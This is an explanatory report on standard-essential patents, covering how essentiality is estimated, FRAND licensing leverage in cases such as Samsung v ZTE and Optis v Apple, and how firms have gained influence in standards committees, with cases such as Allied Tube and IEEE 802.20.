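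Estimates made outside court vary as widely. In an early study of 3G, Goodman and Myers found that 20 percent of declared patents were essential. PA Consulting found 35 percent, and two studies by Japan's Cyber Creative Institute found about 56 percent. The European Commission has cited a range of 10 to 50 percent, according to Kluwer Patent Blog's *What to expect from the European Commission's Group of Experts* (2020). The range has not narrowed much since. *A Framework for Graph-Conditioned Hierarchical Shapley Attribution in Patent Valuation* (2026) puts the share of patents declared to ETSI that are not essential at 25 to 75 percent. Relying on any single figure would be unwise, but even the Cyber Creative Institute's estimate implies that more than four in ten declared patents are not essential.

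The average also hides differences between companies. Baron and Pohlmann note that the share of declared patents that are essential often varies significantly from firm to firm and has been a particularly difficult issue in licensing disputes. Counting declared patents is therefore a poor way to compare two companies' positions, because the company with the longer list may own fewer essential patents.

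More careful checking reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. Bekkers, Tur and colleagues asked 20 patent examiners to carry out 109 assessments of 3G and 4G patents, allowing about eight hours for each. They compared the results with the decisions of patent pools, and included patents that the pools had rejected. Examiners who had the owner's claim chart agreed with the pools 84 percent of the time. The pools' decisions can also be wrong, since pools have some incentive to admit doubtful patents.

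Harhoff, Brachtendorf and Gaessler (2020), in *Truly Standard-Essential Patents?*, tried to automate the assessment of essentiality by measuring how similar a patent's wording is to a standard's. Their program identified only 40 of 166 patents that TCL's assessors had judged essential, though it correctly rejected 216 of 236 others. It did not consider other ways of complying with the standard. The result is a poor guide to what current language models could do.

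### How disclosure rules affect what firms declare

If firms declare too many patents partly because of the disclosure rules, different rules should produce different lists of declared patents. Bekkers, Catalini and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Disclosure rules and declared essential patents*, using the public archives of 13 standards bodies, which contained 4,910 declarations from 926 organisations.

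About half of the declarations were blanket ones. At ETSI, where firms have to list their patents, the average specific declaration named almost 40 patents or applications, about four times as many as at any other body. Companies that mainly sell licences or components were six to eight percentage points more likely to use blanket declarations than companies that sell finished products or services. The economists did not settle on an explanation.

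They then looked at 6,723 US patents that firms had declared or that belonged to the same family as a declared patent. Later patents cited these about 70 percent more often than similar undeclared patents, and owners were about four times as likely to go to court over them. This could mean that standards make patents more important, or that firms declare patents that were already important. To separate these explanations, they matched each declared patent with another that had received the same number of citations before the declaration, and compared what happened afterwards.

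Across all 13 bodies, declared patents gained about 0.17 citations a year relative to their matches. Excluding ETSI, the gain was 0.65, and at ETSI alone declared patents lost 0.25. Bekkers, Catalini and colleagues think ETSI's rule explains the difference. A firm that can make a blanket declaration will probably name only the patents it is confident are essential, while a firm at ETSI has to name doubtful ones too. Inventors give the doubtful patents less attention once the committee has chosen something else.

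Harhoff and colleagues' measure gives this explanation some support. Patents declared to ETSI gained citations after disclosure if their wording was close to the standard's, and lost them if it was not. But similar wording is a weak sign that a patent is essential. ETSI also differs from the other bodies in more than its disclosure rule, since it deals mainly with mobile networks, where there is an active market in licences. The study shows that the lists differ between bodies in a way that fits the explanation, but not that the disclosure rule causes the difference.

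### Importance, validity and value

An essential patent need not cover an important invention. A patent on the order of the fields in a message is essential if the standard requires that order, even if other orders would have worked as well. A patent on a brilliant invention is not essential if manufacturers can implement the standard without it. For example, mobile standards generally specify how a transmitter encodes data and let manufacturers design their own decoders, so a patent on a decoder that uses half the power may not be essential.

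A court can also find that a patent matches the standard but is invalid, for example because someone else had published the idea earlier. In Unwired Planet's dispute with Huawei, the English court held trials on four patents and found two valid and essential, and two invalid. Broad claims are more likely to cover whatever the committee adopts, but also more likely to cover something that already existed. An applicant who removes a detail from a claim to follow a changing draft therefore risks making the claim invalid.

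An essential patent's commercial value depends on what people buy. Patents essential to WiMAX remained essential after operators chose LTE, but few companies had any reason to pay for them. The owner of a patent on an optional feature likewise earns little if manufacturers leave the feature out.

### What a designer needs besides the invention

Good engineering can produce an invention that a committee wants. To turn it into an essential patent, someone also has to write a claim that covers the adopted text and file the application in time.

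A company that sends its design to an ETSI committee before applying for a patent will usually get no European patent on it. ETSI treats what members submit to its committees as open to public inspection unless the chair has accepted it as confidential, and under European patent law, an invention that is already public when the application is filed is no longer new. US law gives inventors a year to file after their own disclosure. A restricted design system would have no information about these rules, so its operator would have to make sure the application was filed before the design was submitted.

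A claim can also match a standard by luck. A broad claim filed early may cover what a committee adopts years later, especially if engineers have few good ways to solve the problem. Firms that follow the committee's work need not rely on luck, and some file patents just before meetings. Someone outside 3GPP can read its published documents and amend pending claims to match them, but only a member can propose a change to the standard's text.

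## What leverage an essential patent gives under a FRAND promise

How much the owner of an essential patent can charge depends on what each side can do to the other if they fail to agree. In spring 2026, three courts valued the renewal of a licence between Samsung and ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, at $392 million, $640 million and $731 million.

### Hold-up

Suppose a committee has to choose between two ways for a phone to encode a signal. One is free, and a firm has a patent on the other, which saves manufacturers 10 cents a phone. Before the committee chooses, no manufacturer would pay more than 10 cents a phone for the patented method, because above that price the free one would cost less overall.

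Once the committee picks the patented method, manufacturers design chips for it and operators build networks that rely on it. A phone maker that wants to avoid the patent would now have to leave the standard, which would cost it $5 a phone in redesign and lost sales. It would pay up to $5 to use the patent, although the invention still saves only 10 cents. It would pay the other $4.90 only because the whole industry has settled on the same method.

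How far the royalty falls below these limits depends on bargaining. If two equally strong sides split the gain from a deal evenly, the royalty is 5 cents before the standard is adopted and $2.50 afterwards. A patent owner that can block the phone maker's Christmas sales may get more than $2.50, and one that is running out of money may get much less. Hold-up means charging more than an invention is worth because the other side can no longer avoid the standard.

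A real phone uses thousands of patents, held by many owners. If three owners each asked for $2.50, the total would exceed the $5 cost of leaving the standard, and the phone maker would do better to leave. But each owner gains from its own demand and bears only part of the loss when the total gets too high.

Patent owners object to treating the 10 cents as a ceiling. If two firms had patents on equally good methods, competition between them before adoption would push the price towards zero, and neither would recover the cost of its research.

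### Hold-out

A phone maker can also start using a patented method without a licence. The patent owner then has to find the phone maker, approach it and, if it won't pay, sue. Patents are mostly national, so the owner may have to prove its case again in each country. If the phone maker risks nothing worse than paying the original royalty years late, it has little reason to hurry. Delaying or refusing a licence while using the patented technology is called hold-out.

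Delay can also reduce the total the phone maker pays. Suppose the fair royalty is 10 cents per phone and the phone maker sells 100 million phones a year, so it owes $10 million a year. If it delays paying for nine years and the law lets the patent owner claim royalties only for the last six, the phone maker saves $30 million.

Economists disagree about which problem is worse. Mark Lemley and Carl Shapiro argued in 2007 that when a patent covers a small part of a complex product, the threat of an injunction, a court order to stop selling, lets its owner charge far more than the patent is worth. Alexander Galetovic, Stephen Haber and Ross Levine tested this hold-up theory in 2015. They reasoned that if hold-up were common, prices should fall more slowly in industries that rely on essential patents, but they found that quality-adjusted prices in those industries had fallen faster than anywhere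 else in the US economy. However, phones also benefit from rapid improvements in chips, and the comparison can't show how much cheaper phones would have been with lower royalties.

Evidence of hold-up and hold-out is hard to get because companies usually keep their licences confidential, and nobody can observe the price they would have agreed on before the committee made its choice. A high royalty could result from hold-up or a valuable portfolio, and a low one from hold-out or weak patents. Both problems may well exist at once, with small manufacturers paying too much and large ones too little.

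### What the promise permits and forbids

When someone tells ETSI about an essential patent, ETSI asks the owner for an irrevocable promise to license it on FRAND terms. If the owner refuses, the committee is supposed to use another technology. ETSI does not define FRAND or set royalties, and its guide on patents leaves licensing terms to the companies.

Under the promise, an owner may charge for its patent, choose between a lump sum and a royalty on each phone, and sue a company that won't take a licence. It may not refuse to license a company that will accept FRAND terms, or use the threat of an injunction to get more than those terms allow. It also may not discriminate, but the UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that an owner need not give every licensee the best price it has given anyone.

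English courts ask what a willing licensor and a willing licensee would agree. In *Samsung Electronics Co, Ltd v ZTE Corporation*, the judge, Meade (2026), adopted an earlier court's explanation that a willing licensor is not intent on hold-up and a willing licensee is not intent on hold-out. Whether the actual companies are willing doesn't affect the price. But FRAND also covers how they behave, so both have to negotiate in good faith.

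An implementer can enforce the promise even without an agreement with the patent owner. ETSI's policy is a contract under French law, as the statement of facts for a UK Supreme Court case explains, and French law lets a third party rely on a promise made for its benefit. Implementers mostly use the promise as a defence when an owner asks for an injunction. They can also go to court first and ask a judge to set the terms, as Samsung did. An owner that never made the promise is not bound by it, although competition law may still restrict what the owner can do.

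### How injunctions change the bargain

In the example above, the phone maker would pay up to $5 because the alternative was to leave the standard. If the owner could get only money from a court, the alternative would be to pay whatever royalty the court set. A phone maker that expected a judge to award 10 cents would refuse to pay $2.50. Much of FRAND law is therefore about when an owner that has made the promise can still get an injunction.

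The EU's Court of Justice held in *Huawei v ZTE* (2015) that the owner of an essential patent can seek an injunction without abusing a dominant position if it follows certain steps. The owner must first tell the other company which patent it is infringing and how. If the company replies that it wants a licence on FRAND terms, the owner must make a written offer and explain how it calculated the royalty. The company must respond without delaying tactics and, if it rejects the offer, make a FRAND counter-offer. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, the company must provide security for what it may owe.

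In *Unwired Planet v Huawei* (2020), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that English courts can set the terms of a worldwide licence. They can rule only on the validity of UK patents, but they can bar a company from selling in the UK if it infringes one of these patents and refuses the worldwide licence. Two valid and essential patents were enough for Unwired Planet to obtain a price for its whole portfolio.

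A FRAND injunction from an English court ends if the implementer takes the licence. In their disputes in Munich and at the Unified Patent Court (UPC), which hears patent cases for most EU countries, Samsung and ZTE both asked for injunctions without that condition. A court can grant such an injunction long before an English court has settled the price, so a company that expects one has a reason to pay more than it thinks the patents are worth.

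### The dispute over interim licences

English courts have responded with interim licences. The judge declares that a willing owner would license its patents while the case continues, in return for a provisional payment that can change after the final ruling. To set the payment, judges have used a "mid-point" approach, which starts halfway between the two sides' proposals. They developed this approach further in a case that Warner Bros. Discovery and Paramount brought against Nokia, according to the November issue of WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026).

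An owner that ignores the declaration risks appearing to have broken its FRAND promise, even though the declaration does not order it to grant anything. German courts and the UPC regard such declarations as interference with their power over patents in their territory. The March 2026 issue of WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* describes "anti-interim-license" injunctions, which forbid a party to pursue an interim licence elsewhere. English judges have responded with orders that protect their proceedings from foreign ones.

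In June 2025 an English judge made an interim licence declaration for Samsung in its dispute with ZTE. In July Samsung cited the declaration in a complaint to ETSI that ZTE was breaking ETSI's patent policy, and in August ETSI's secretariat started disciplinary proceedings. ZTE then went to the regional court in Munich. On 14 October, without hearing Samsung first, the court ordered it to withdraw the complaint. Samsung did so two days later, and ETSI dropped the case.

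At the end of October the English Court of Appeal set the declaration aside. The companies had agreed on an interim licence and all its terms except which country's court would set the final terms. The judges took what WilmerHale calls a "jurisdiction-neutral" approach, under which a later FRAND ruling could adjust the interim payment.

In India, the Delhi High Court can instead require an implementer to put up security while a case is pending, as it did in disputes involving the phone makers Xiaomi and Transsion. This protects the patent owner against hold-out without the court first having to decide the price of a licence.

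### Samsung v ZTE: three prices for one renewal

Samsung and ZTE signed a patent licence in 2021. When it ended in 2023, they promised not to sue each other for a year. Under the renewal, each would license its patents to the other, but Samsung would pay because it sells far more phones. They agreed on almost everything except the amount. Samsung argued for no more than $200 million, and ZTE for $731 million.

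By the time of the London judgment, the dispute had reached courts in England, China, Germany, Brazil and the United States, as well as the Unified Patent Court. Meade repeated a fellow judge's view that this much litigation is a symptom of a dysfunctional system whose main fault is ETSI's lack of a procedure for resolving disputes.

#### London

Meade looked for a comparable licence, one whose price could indicate what Samsung should pay. ZTE wanted him to use Samsung's licences from Ericsson, Nokia and InterDigital, which had cost Samsung more. He refused because those companies' patents were very different from ZTE's, and the companies were expert at licensing and willing to go to court. He thought it highly likely that Samsung had paid them for their technology but also, in substantial part, to avoid injunctions.

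He started instead from a licence that ZTE had granted Apple in 2020, although he thought the price was too low. US sanctions had devastated ZTE's phone business, and its managers wanted cash. They told Apple and Samsung at the start that they would accept less for a quick deal. ZTE had very little experience of licensing out its patents, was not ready to license its 5G patents, and appeared to have little willingness or ability to sue. It was "materially outmatched" by two of the most experienced licensing teams in the industry.

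The judge did not call this hold-out, because nobody had alleged bad faith or deliberate delay and the negotiators' job was to get the best price. But he held that ZTE could now insist on full value, and he raised the amount Apple had paid. Cleary Gottlieb's *Competing Global FRAND Determinations* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports a combined increase of 21 percent, based on adjustments of 12.5 percent for the discount ZTE gave as a first-time licensor and 5 percent for the low price of its 5G patents. The total makes sense if the two adjustments are discounts from the full price, since a price that is 17.5 percent too low has to rise by about 21 percent. Applied as successive increases, they would add only 18 percent.

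The sanctions and ZTE's general weakness influenced the size of these adjustments. The judge also corrected for the heavy discount ZTE had given on past sales, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Samsung v ZTE FRAND judgment Press Summary* (2026). He arrived at $392 million for a five-year licence. He found that Samsung owed nothing for 2024 because the promise not to sue had released it.

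#### Munich

The Munich court used a top-down method, which starts with the total royalty on a phone and divides it among patent owners. It assumed that the owners of all mobile patents should together receive 8 percent of a phone's price, and it used an average price of $170. It took ZTE's share of the patents to be 5.7 percent, a figure from Samsung's expert.

- All owners: 8% × $170 = $13.60 a phone
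- ZTE: 5.7% × $13.60 = about $0.77 a phone

The court then took off 30 percent because Samsung sells so many phones and added 10 percent for what it considered Samsung's poor conduct in the negotiations, which left roughly 60 cents. Over the whole licence, this came to an upper limit of $798 million, which the court used to find that ZTE's offer was FRAND.

It did not need to set a price, but it explained which price it would have chosen. It halved the payment for past sales because the companies disputed what the 2021 licence covered. It also took 20 percent off the amount that ZTE would notionally owe for Samsung's patents. These changes brought the net payment to $640 million.

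The 8 percent matters most in this calculation, because each percentage point is worth nearly 10 cents a phone before the adjustments. WilmerHale, which has acted for Apple in another licensing case, notes that the court cited no evidence for the 8 percent. ZTE's share is also uncertain, because it depends on how many patents are truly essential. The court later concluded that it should have reduced the value of ZTE's patents by 15 percent, because Chinese state incentives encourage firms to file patents.

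The Munich court had not seen the two licences that mattered most in London, Apple's from 2020 and Samsung's from 2021. In German cases the claimant largely controls which licences the court sees. The Munich court still rejected both as comparables because of the sanctions and ZTE's inexperience, whereas the London court treated ZTE's weakness as a reason to adjust a price.

#### Chongqing

The Chongqing court accepted ZTE's figure of $731 million. For patents on 2G to 4G, it used the companies' 2021 licence. For 5G, it combined a top-down calculation with Samsung's licence from Nokia, which the London court had rejected. According to ip fray, a website that reports on patent disputes, the payment covers 2024 to 2029 and, for 5G patents, also 2019 to 2023. Unlike the London court, the Chongqing court required Samsung to pay for 2024.

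| Court | Amount | Period | Main basis | Legal effect in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | $392 million | Five years | ZTE's 2020 licence to Apple, with increases | A declaration. Samsung had promised to accept the terms, but ZTE had not |
| Munich | $640 million, as an indication | Five years | 8% of the average phone price, times ZTE's share | The amount bound nobody, but ZTE also won an injunction |
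| Chongqing | $731 million | 2024 to 2029, plus 5G for 2019 to 2023 | The 2021 licence, Samsung's licence from Nokia and a top-down calculation | Samsung could appeal, and Chinese courts had yet to rule on infringement |

Divided evenly over the main licence period, Munich's figure comes to $128 million a year, Chongqing's to $122 million and London's to $78 million. The comparison is rough because the courts treated past sales differently.

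The injunction gave ZTE more immediate leverage than any of the amounts. ip fray (2026) reported that the Munich court granted it on 30 April and denied Samsung one. According to *As Many as Three Incompatible FRAND Judgments Before Breakfast* (2026), a post on the legal blog Comparative Patent Remedies, the injunction would apparently keep Samsung's products off the German market until Samsung took a licence to at least the patents in that case. ZTE also had a preliminary injunction in Brazil. Samsung had gone to court in London first and won the lowest figure, but it still had reason to pay more than that to settle.

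#### The cost of inexperience

ZTE owned a substantial patent portfolio in 2020 but got a poor price for it. About five years later it was suing in Chongqing, Munich, Mannheim and Brazil, and one court had accepted its full demand. Patents alone had not enabled it to choose a court, wait for a better offer or make a credible threat.

The 21 percent only roughly measures what that ability is worth, because Meade assessed ZTE's inexperience together with the sanctions and its need for cash, and he had no evidence from Apple about the negotiations. The value of the 5G patents had also changed as more people bought 5G phones. The case is still unusually good evidence, because the judge had read the negotiation history and tried to put a price on ZTE's weakness.

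A restricted design system that produced good inventions would not give its operator any of this skill, but the operator could hire lawyers or sell the patents to a firm that already employs them.

### Optis v Apple: leverage from bought patents

Optis is an American firm that licenses patents and makes no phones. Its mobile patents came from Ericsson, LG, Panasonic and Samsung. Under sale agreements from 2013, some sellers received a share of the royalties. At the time of the London royalty trial, the portfolio had 135 patent families, but only 83 mattered to Apple because it already had a licence from Ericsson. The courts treated the patents as average in quality.

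Optis approached Apple around the beginning of 2017. That December it asked for the equivalent of $1.15 a phone, and in April 2018 Apple offered $35 million in total. Optis sued in London and Texas in February 2019. It chose seven UK patents to enforce. After four trials and several appeals, the English courts found all seven valid and six of them essential and infringed.

Apple wanted to see the price before deciding whether to take a licence from Optis. In 2021, an English court ruled that Apple could rely on the FRAND promise only if it first committed to whatever licence the court set. Otherwise, Optis could have an injunction. This removed much of the advantage of delay, because Apple could no longer wait for the price and then leave the UK market if it was too high.

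The price remained very uncertain. The High Court set it at $56.43 million in 2023. In 2025 the Court of Appeal raised it to $502 million for 2013 to 2027, at 15 cents a unit, according to the UK Supreme Court's official case summary, *Optis Cellular Technology LLC and others (Respondents) v Apple Retail UK Limited*. Both figures exclude interest. In Texas, juries awarded Optis $506.2 million and then $300 million, but judges threw out both awards. A third jury found in February 2026 that Apple had not infringed the US patents.

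#### What the Supreme Court decided

On 2 December 2026 the UK Supreme Court overturned the $502 million award without setting a new royalty. It agreed with the Court of Appeal that the High Court judge had been wrong to reject all the accounting experts' evidence and use his own method. He had averaged Apple's licences with other companies, including some licences that were plainly unsuitable, hoping that their faults would cancel out. The Supreme Court saw no evidence that they would. It also held that an appeal court can set a FRAND royalty itself if it has all the material it needs.

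The Court of Appeal had also made errors, including relying partly on a licence between Optis and Google. *The U.K. Supreme Court's Decision in Optis v. Apple* (Comparative Patent Remedies, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court considered the price in that licence too high to be reliable. Google is a large company but sells relatively few phones, so overpaying Optis for its patents could have been cheaper than fighting in court.

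The Court of Appeal was also wrong to hold that an owner can claim the highest royalty when several would be FRAND, and to disregard the time limit for lawsuits, usually six years, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Wins UK Court Ruling Overturning $502M Patent License Award to Optis* (2026), a Reuters report. The time limit can reduce how much an owner recovers after a long delay, which gives owners a reason to sue earlier.

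A different High Court judge will now set the royalty from scratch. Comparative Patent Remedies predicts a figure between $56 million and $502 million. Apple has to take a licence, but nearly ten years after the first approach it still does not know the price.

#### Hold-up and hold-out in one case

The judgment contains evidence of both problems. The High Court judge had found that most of Optis's other licensees were small companies that it could put under significant pressure. If every patent owner charged Optis's average rates, no manufacturer could stay in business. He also found that Optis had signed these licences to use as comparables in its case against Apple, rather than for the money. This strategy failed because the courts refused to rely on the licences.

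Apple insisted on negotiating patent by patent and on ignoring the standard's value to its products. The High Court judge found that neither demand was FRAND, and the Supreme Court regarded most of Apple's licences as unreliable because of this strategy. Qualcomm was an exception. It had refused to supply the 5G chips that Apple needed for new iPhones until Apple accepted its terms, so its leverage came from controlling a component as well as from its patents.

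Optis had not invented the technology, but it had the money and expertise to enforce the patents. CSIRO, an Australian research agency, has also collected Wi-Fi royalties without making Wi-Fi products. A patent owner that makes nothing is in one respect stronger than ZTE or Samsung, because it has no products that an opponent could threaten to sue over.

### Patent pools and Tesla v InterDigital

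Patent owners without a licensing department can put their patents in a pool, whose administrator negotiates for all of them. A manufacturer then faces one price for many patents. Tesla challenged the price of a 5G licence from Avanci, which runs a pool for carmakers. On 27 July 2026, the UK Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed but did not decide whether Avanci's price was too high. Monckton Chambers' *Tesla v InterDigital & Avanci* (2026) reports that English courts can decide what terms would be FRAND for a licence to a whole pool. Solicitors Journal's *Tesla v InterDigital* says they can do so even if the pool's operator never made a promise to a standards body.

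### Royalty-free standards

Some standards bodies avoid disputes over royalties by setting them at zero. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for web pages and browsers, requires participants to license their essential patents for free. The Alliance for Open Media, whose members include Google, Amazon and Netflix, has a similar rule for its video codec AV1. These companies earn money from services that use the standard, so wide adoption can be worth more to them than royalties. Under such a rule, a designer can still influence what everyone builds but cannot charge royalties on the essential patents.

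A royalty-free promise binds only those who make it. Sisvel, a licensing company, runs a patent pool for the AV1 video codec and asks manufacturers to pay for patents it considers essential.

In 2017 Makan Delrahim, then head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, warned that members of a standards body could act as a buyers' cartel and use the body's rules to force down the price of inventions. He considered hold-out a more serious problem than hold-up. A royalty of zero is the extreme case of such price-cutting, and it would most hurt a firm that does research but sells no products.

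This warning reflected a wider policy. Delrahim had stressed that patents are property and that antitrust law should not police broken FRAND promises. Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers University, replied in 2019 that the law limits property owners' rights in many ways, so calling a patent property is no reason to keep antitrust law out of standards. His argument does not settle whether a zero royalty is fair to inventors, which depends largely on what alternatives they have. An inventor who dislikes the web consortium's terms can stay out and license the invention to others, but this is little help if every likely customer belongs to the consortium.

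## Votes, offices and alliances in standards committees

Someone who only submits proposals to a committee has less influence over a standard's text than the people who run the meetings, draft the compromises or bring votes.

### What an office adds

An ordinary contributor can submit a document, argue for it and object to other people's, but the chair decides when the group discusses each document and for how long. When there are hundreds of documents for a week-long meeting, the group may not get to a proposal at the end of Friday's agenda. The chair also judges, without a set formula, whether the remaining objections are serious enough to prevent consensus. If the chair declares a working agreement, it is up to the opponents to force a vote.

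When a discussion stalls, the chair can ask one delegate, often the rapporteur, to bring back a compromise text, and that delegate chooses which options go into it. In the electricity meter example, the choice between "a threshold" and "the threshold that the base station has sent" decided whether a patent was essential.

In ISO, a national delegation casts its country's single vote. Companies have no vote, but they can join the national committees that instruct the delegations, and a multinational can do so in several countries. A large enough minority of delegations can block a draft by voting together.

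Standards bodies fill these offices in different ways. 3GPP's groups elect their chairs for two-year terms. In ISO, the national body that runs a committee's secretariat nominates the chair. When IEEE (2006) needed a vice-chair for a troubled working group, it asked for a letter on the candidate's abilities, a CV, two references and a truthful disclosure of affiliation. It also wanted someone willing to serve until the group finished or abandoned the standard. Few people can promise that unless an employer pays for their time and travel. ETSI (2026) lets individuals contribute code to its software groups but reserves the posts of chair and vice-chair in the leadership group for organisations.

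### Consensus as a war of attrition

Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model a committee in which two sponsors each want their own design and cannot compromise or pay each other to agree. Each waits for the other to give way, which economists call a war of attrition.

Suppose the industry would gain $150 million from firm A's design and $200 million from firm B's. The firm whose design is chosen gets 60 percent of the gain, because its products are ready first or it owns the patents, and the other firm gets 40 percent. A would earn $90 million from its own design and $80 million from B's, so it prefers its own even though B's is worth more to the industry.

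Neither firm knows how good the other's design is. If a firm gives way, its earnings depend on its rival's design, but if it holds out and wins, they depend on its own. A firm with a better design therefore has more to gain by waiting. In Farrell and Simcoe's equilibrium it waits longer, so the firm with the weaker design drops out first and the committee adopts the better design.

The wait can be long. Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest as v = (W − L)/L, where W and L are the winner's and loser's shares. A firm whose design has quality q gives way at time

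t(q) = (v/r) × [log μ − log K(q)]

Here r is the yearly cost of delay, μ is the average quality of designs, and K(q) is the part of that average that comes from designs of quality q or higher. Doubling v doubles the wait.

The table applies this formula to a hypothetical case in which delay costs 10 percent a year. Design values follow a Pareto distribution, with many modest designs and a few excellent ones. The minimum value is $100 million and the average is $200 million. The last column averages over all possible pairs of the two firms' designs.

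| Winner's and loser's shares | When firm A gives way | Average value after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | At once | $267 million |
| 60% and 40% | After 2.0 years | $229 million |
| 67% and 33% | After 4.1 years | $200 million |
| 75% and 25% | After 8.1 years | $160 million |

Tossing a coin on the first day would give $200 million on average, so waiting is better only if the winner gets less than twice as much as the loser. Even then, waiting can be worse than a coin toss for a particular pair. With a 60/40 split, the two-year wait reduces the value of B's design from $200 million to $163 million, while a coin toss between A and B would have given $175 million on average.

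### When a neutral chair helps

Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral participant who does not know which design is better but can end the wait by choosing at random. For many common distributions of quality, this participant should wait a while before choosing. By then the sponsors of poor designs have given way, so a random choice does less harm.

If a design is equally likely to be worth any amount up to $400 million, and the winner gets 60 percent, the neutral participant should step in once any firm with a design worth less than $200 million would have given way. If the winner gets 75 percent, the threshold falls to $80 million because waiting costs more. Firms with weak designs still give way before the coin toss because they expect to earn more from a smaller share of a good design than from a larger share of a bad one.

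A neutral chair therefore helps most when the sponsors have a lot to gain from winning. A government deadline, a member with the deciding vote or a large customer could have the same effect, but a chair who works for one of the sponsors could not. Openly tossing a coin would also encourage firms to submit weak proposals.

In the model, only quality makes a firm willing to wait. In practice, a small firm may need a standard sooner than a large one, so the large firm's design can win. Committees also find compromises that are not possible in the model. One committee settled a dispute over modems by putting both protocols into the standard. But an IEEE group on ultra-wideband radio could not reconcile two alliances and disbanded in 2006 after three years.

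The model fits some of the evidence from real committees. Simcoe found that the IETF took longer to reach decisions where there were signs of stronger vested interest. A FRAND promise should shorten the wait, because it limits what the winner can charge. Better engineering can lengthen the wait, because if A improves its design but still loses, the only effect is that A holds out longer before the committee adopts B's.

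### Hydrolevel and a chairman's letter

An officer can sometimes use the authority of a standards body without any vote. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes boiler safety codes that many US laws and regulations incorporate. Hydrolevel, which made a boiler safety device, had won a customer from a competitor, McDonnell & Miller. James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for the relevant part of the code.

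James and his colleagues met Hardin, the subcommittee's chairman. McDonnell & Miller then wrote to ASME to ask whether a device with a feature like Hydrolevel's met the code. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who prepared an "unofficial response" that in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe. ASME sent the response on its stationery with a staff member's signature, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers.

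The two men exploited ASME's practice of letting a subcommittee chairman answer questions about the code. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the US Supreme Court held 6–3 that ASME was liable because its officers had appeared to act with its authority, whether or not it had approved their conduct or benefited from it. The majority reasoned that a narrower rule would encourage ASME to know as little as possible about its officers' actions. After a retrial on damages, the case settled for $4.75 million. In *Legal Implications of Standards and Certification Activities* (2017), ASME required people to accept its ethics and conflict-of-interest policies in writing before their first committee appointment.

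### Allied Tube and a packed meeting

The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many US state and local governments adopt as law. Until the 1980s the code allowed steel tubing for electrical wires but not plastic. A maker of plastic tubing proposed adding it. The association's technical panel first rejected the proposal, then reversed its decision in December 1979 after further fact-finding and field demonstrations, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit.

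The proposal still needed a simple majority of members at the annual meeting in May 1980. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the steel industry recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Allied Tube, the largest steel tubing producer, recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. Few recruits had the technical documents they needed to follow the meeting, and none spoke against the proposal. It lost by 394 votes to 390. Without their votes, it would have passed by 390 to about 164.

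The steel companies exploited a rule that let new members vote at once. Counsel told the U.S. Supreme Court that the association also allowed interested members to choose representatives and instruct them how to vote. The association's board rejected an appeal because the companies had circumvented its rules without violating them.

The jury found that nobody had broken the rules and that Allied had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic tubing was unsafe because it might give off toxic fumes in a fire. But it also found that Allied had subverted the process, and awarded $3.8 million, which the law tripled. The Supreme Court ruled seven to two that Allied was not immune from antitrust law just because governments adopt the code, and that following the association's rules did not by itself make Allied's conduct valid.

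By then the association had approved plastic tubing for buildings of fewer than three storeys in the 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. It now lets members vote at its technical meeting only if they joined at least 180 days earlier.

### IEEE 802.20 and consultants' votes

IEEE's 802.20 working group was writing a standard for mobile broadband in fast-moving vehicles. Its members voted as individuals, so it mattered who was paying them. Members from Intel and Motorola filed appeals alleging that consultants were voting as a bloc for Qualcomm, according to Next TV's *802.20 Standards Work Group Halted at IEEE*. The chair acknowledged being a Qualcomm consultant. Qualcomm accused Intel and Motorola of stalling the work to protect WiMAX, a competing technology, according to Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard*.

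In May 2006, IEEE's standards association told the 802.20 group in a memo that disclosures of affiliation had been "materially incomplete" (quoted in Mills, 2006, *Update on IEEE 802.20*). On 8 June, the association's standards board suspended the group until October. Mills, who chaired the board, cited three pending appeals, a lack of transparency and possible "dominance" (Mills, 2006, *Status of 802.20*).

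The board invited written submissions, held a hearing in September and then replaced the group's officers. Under the new rules, IEEE counted members as affiliated with anyone who had paid for or sponsored their participation, even indirectly. It put members without conflicts of interest in charge of supervision. According to IEEE's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest* (2006), these members had to look for attempts to force a standard through or deliberately block one.

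Concerns about dominance continued. In 2007 IEEE gave each company or other entity one vote, however many people it sent, and the 802.20 group then voted unanimously to send its draft to a ballot, according to Microwave Journal's *IEEE Modifies Balloting Procedures in IEEE 802.20*. IEEE approved the standard in 2008, but it was never widely used.

### Office Open XML and national votes

ISO's fast-track procedure lets certain outside organisations submit a finished standard for a vote, without the usual years of drafting in committee. Ecma International, an industry standards body, used it to submit Office Open XML, a standard of about 6,000 pages for the file format of Microsoft's Office programs.

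The first ballot closed in September 2007 and failed both of ISO's tests. Of the 32 participating national bodies that voted yes or no, 17 (53 percent) approved, short of the required two-thirds. Of all 69 national bodies that voted yes or no, 18 (26 percent) voted no, just over the limit of a quarter.

Because countries cast the votes, companies competed for influence in national committees. In Sweden, more than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the committee shortly before it voted. Microsoft acknowledged that an employee had offered partners marketing support in return for taking part. The Swedish body cancelled the result because one company had voted twice, and Sweden then abstained. As in Allied Tube, newcomers could join and vote almost immediately.

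In February 2008 delegates met in Geneva for five days to consider about a thousand responses to the comments on the first ballot. They decided most of the responses in a single written vote, without discussion. National bodies could then change their positions. By the end of March, 24 of 32 participating members had approved, or 75 percent, and 10 of 71 national bodies had voted no. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. ISO and its partner body IEC rejected the appeals and published the standard in November.

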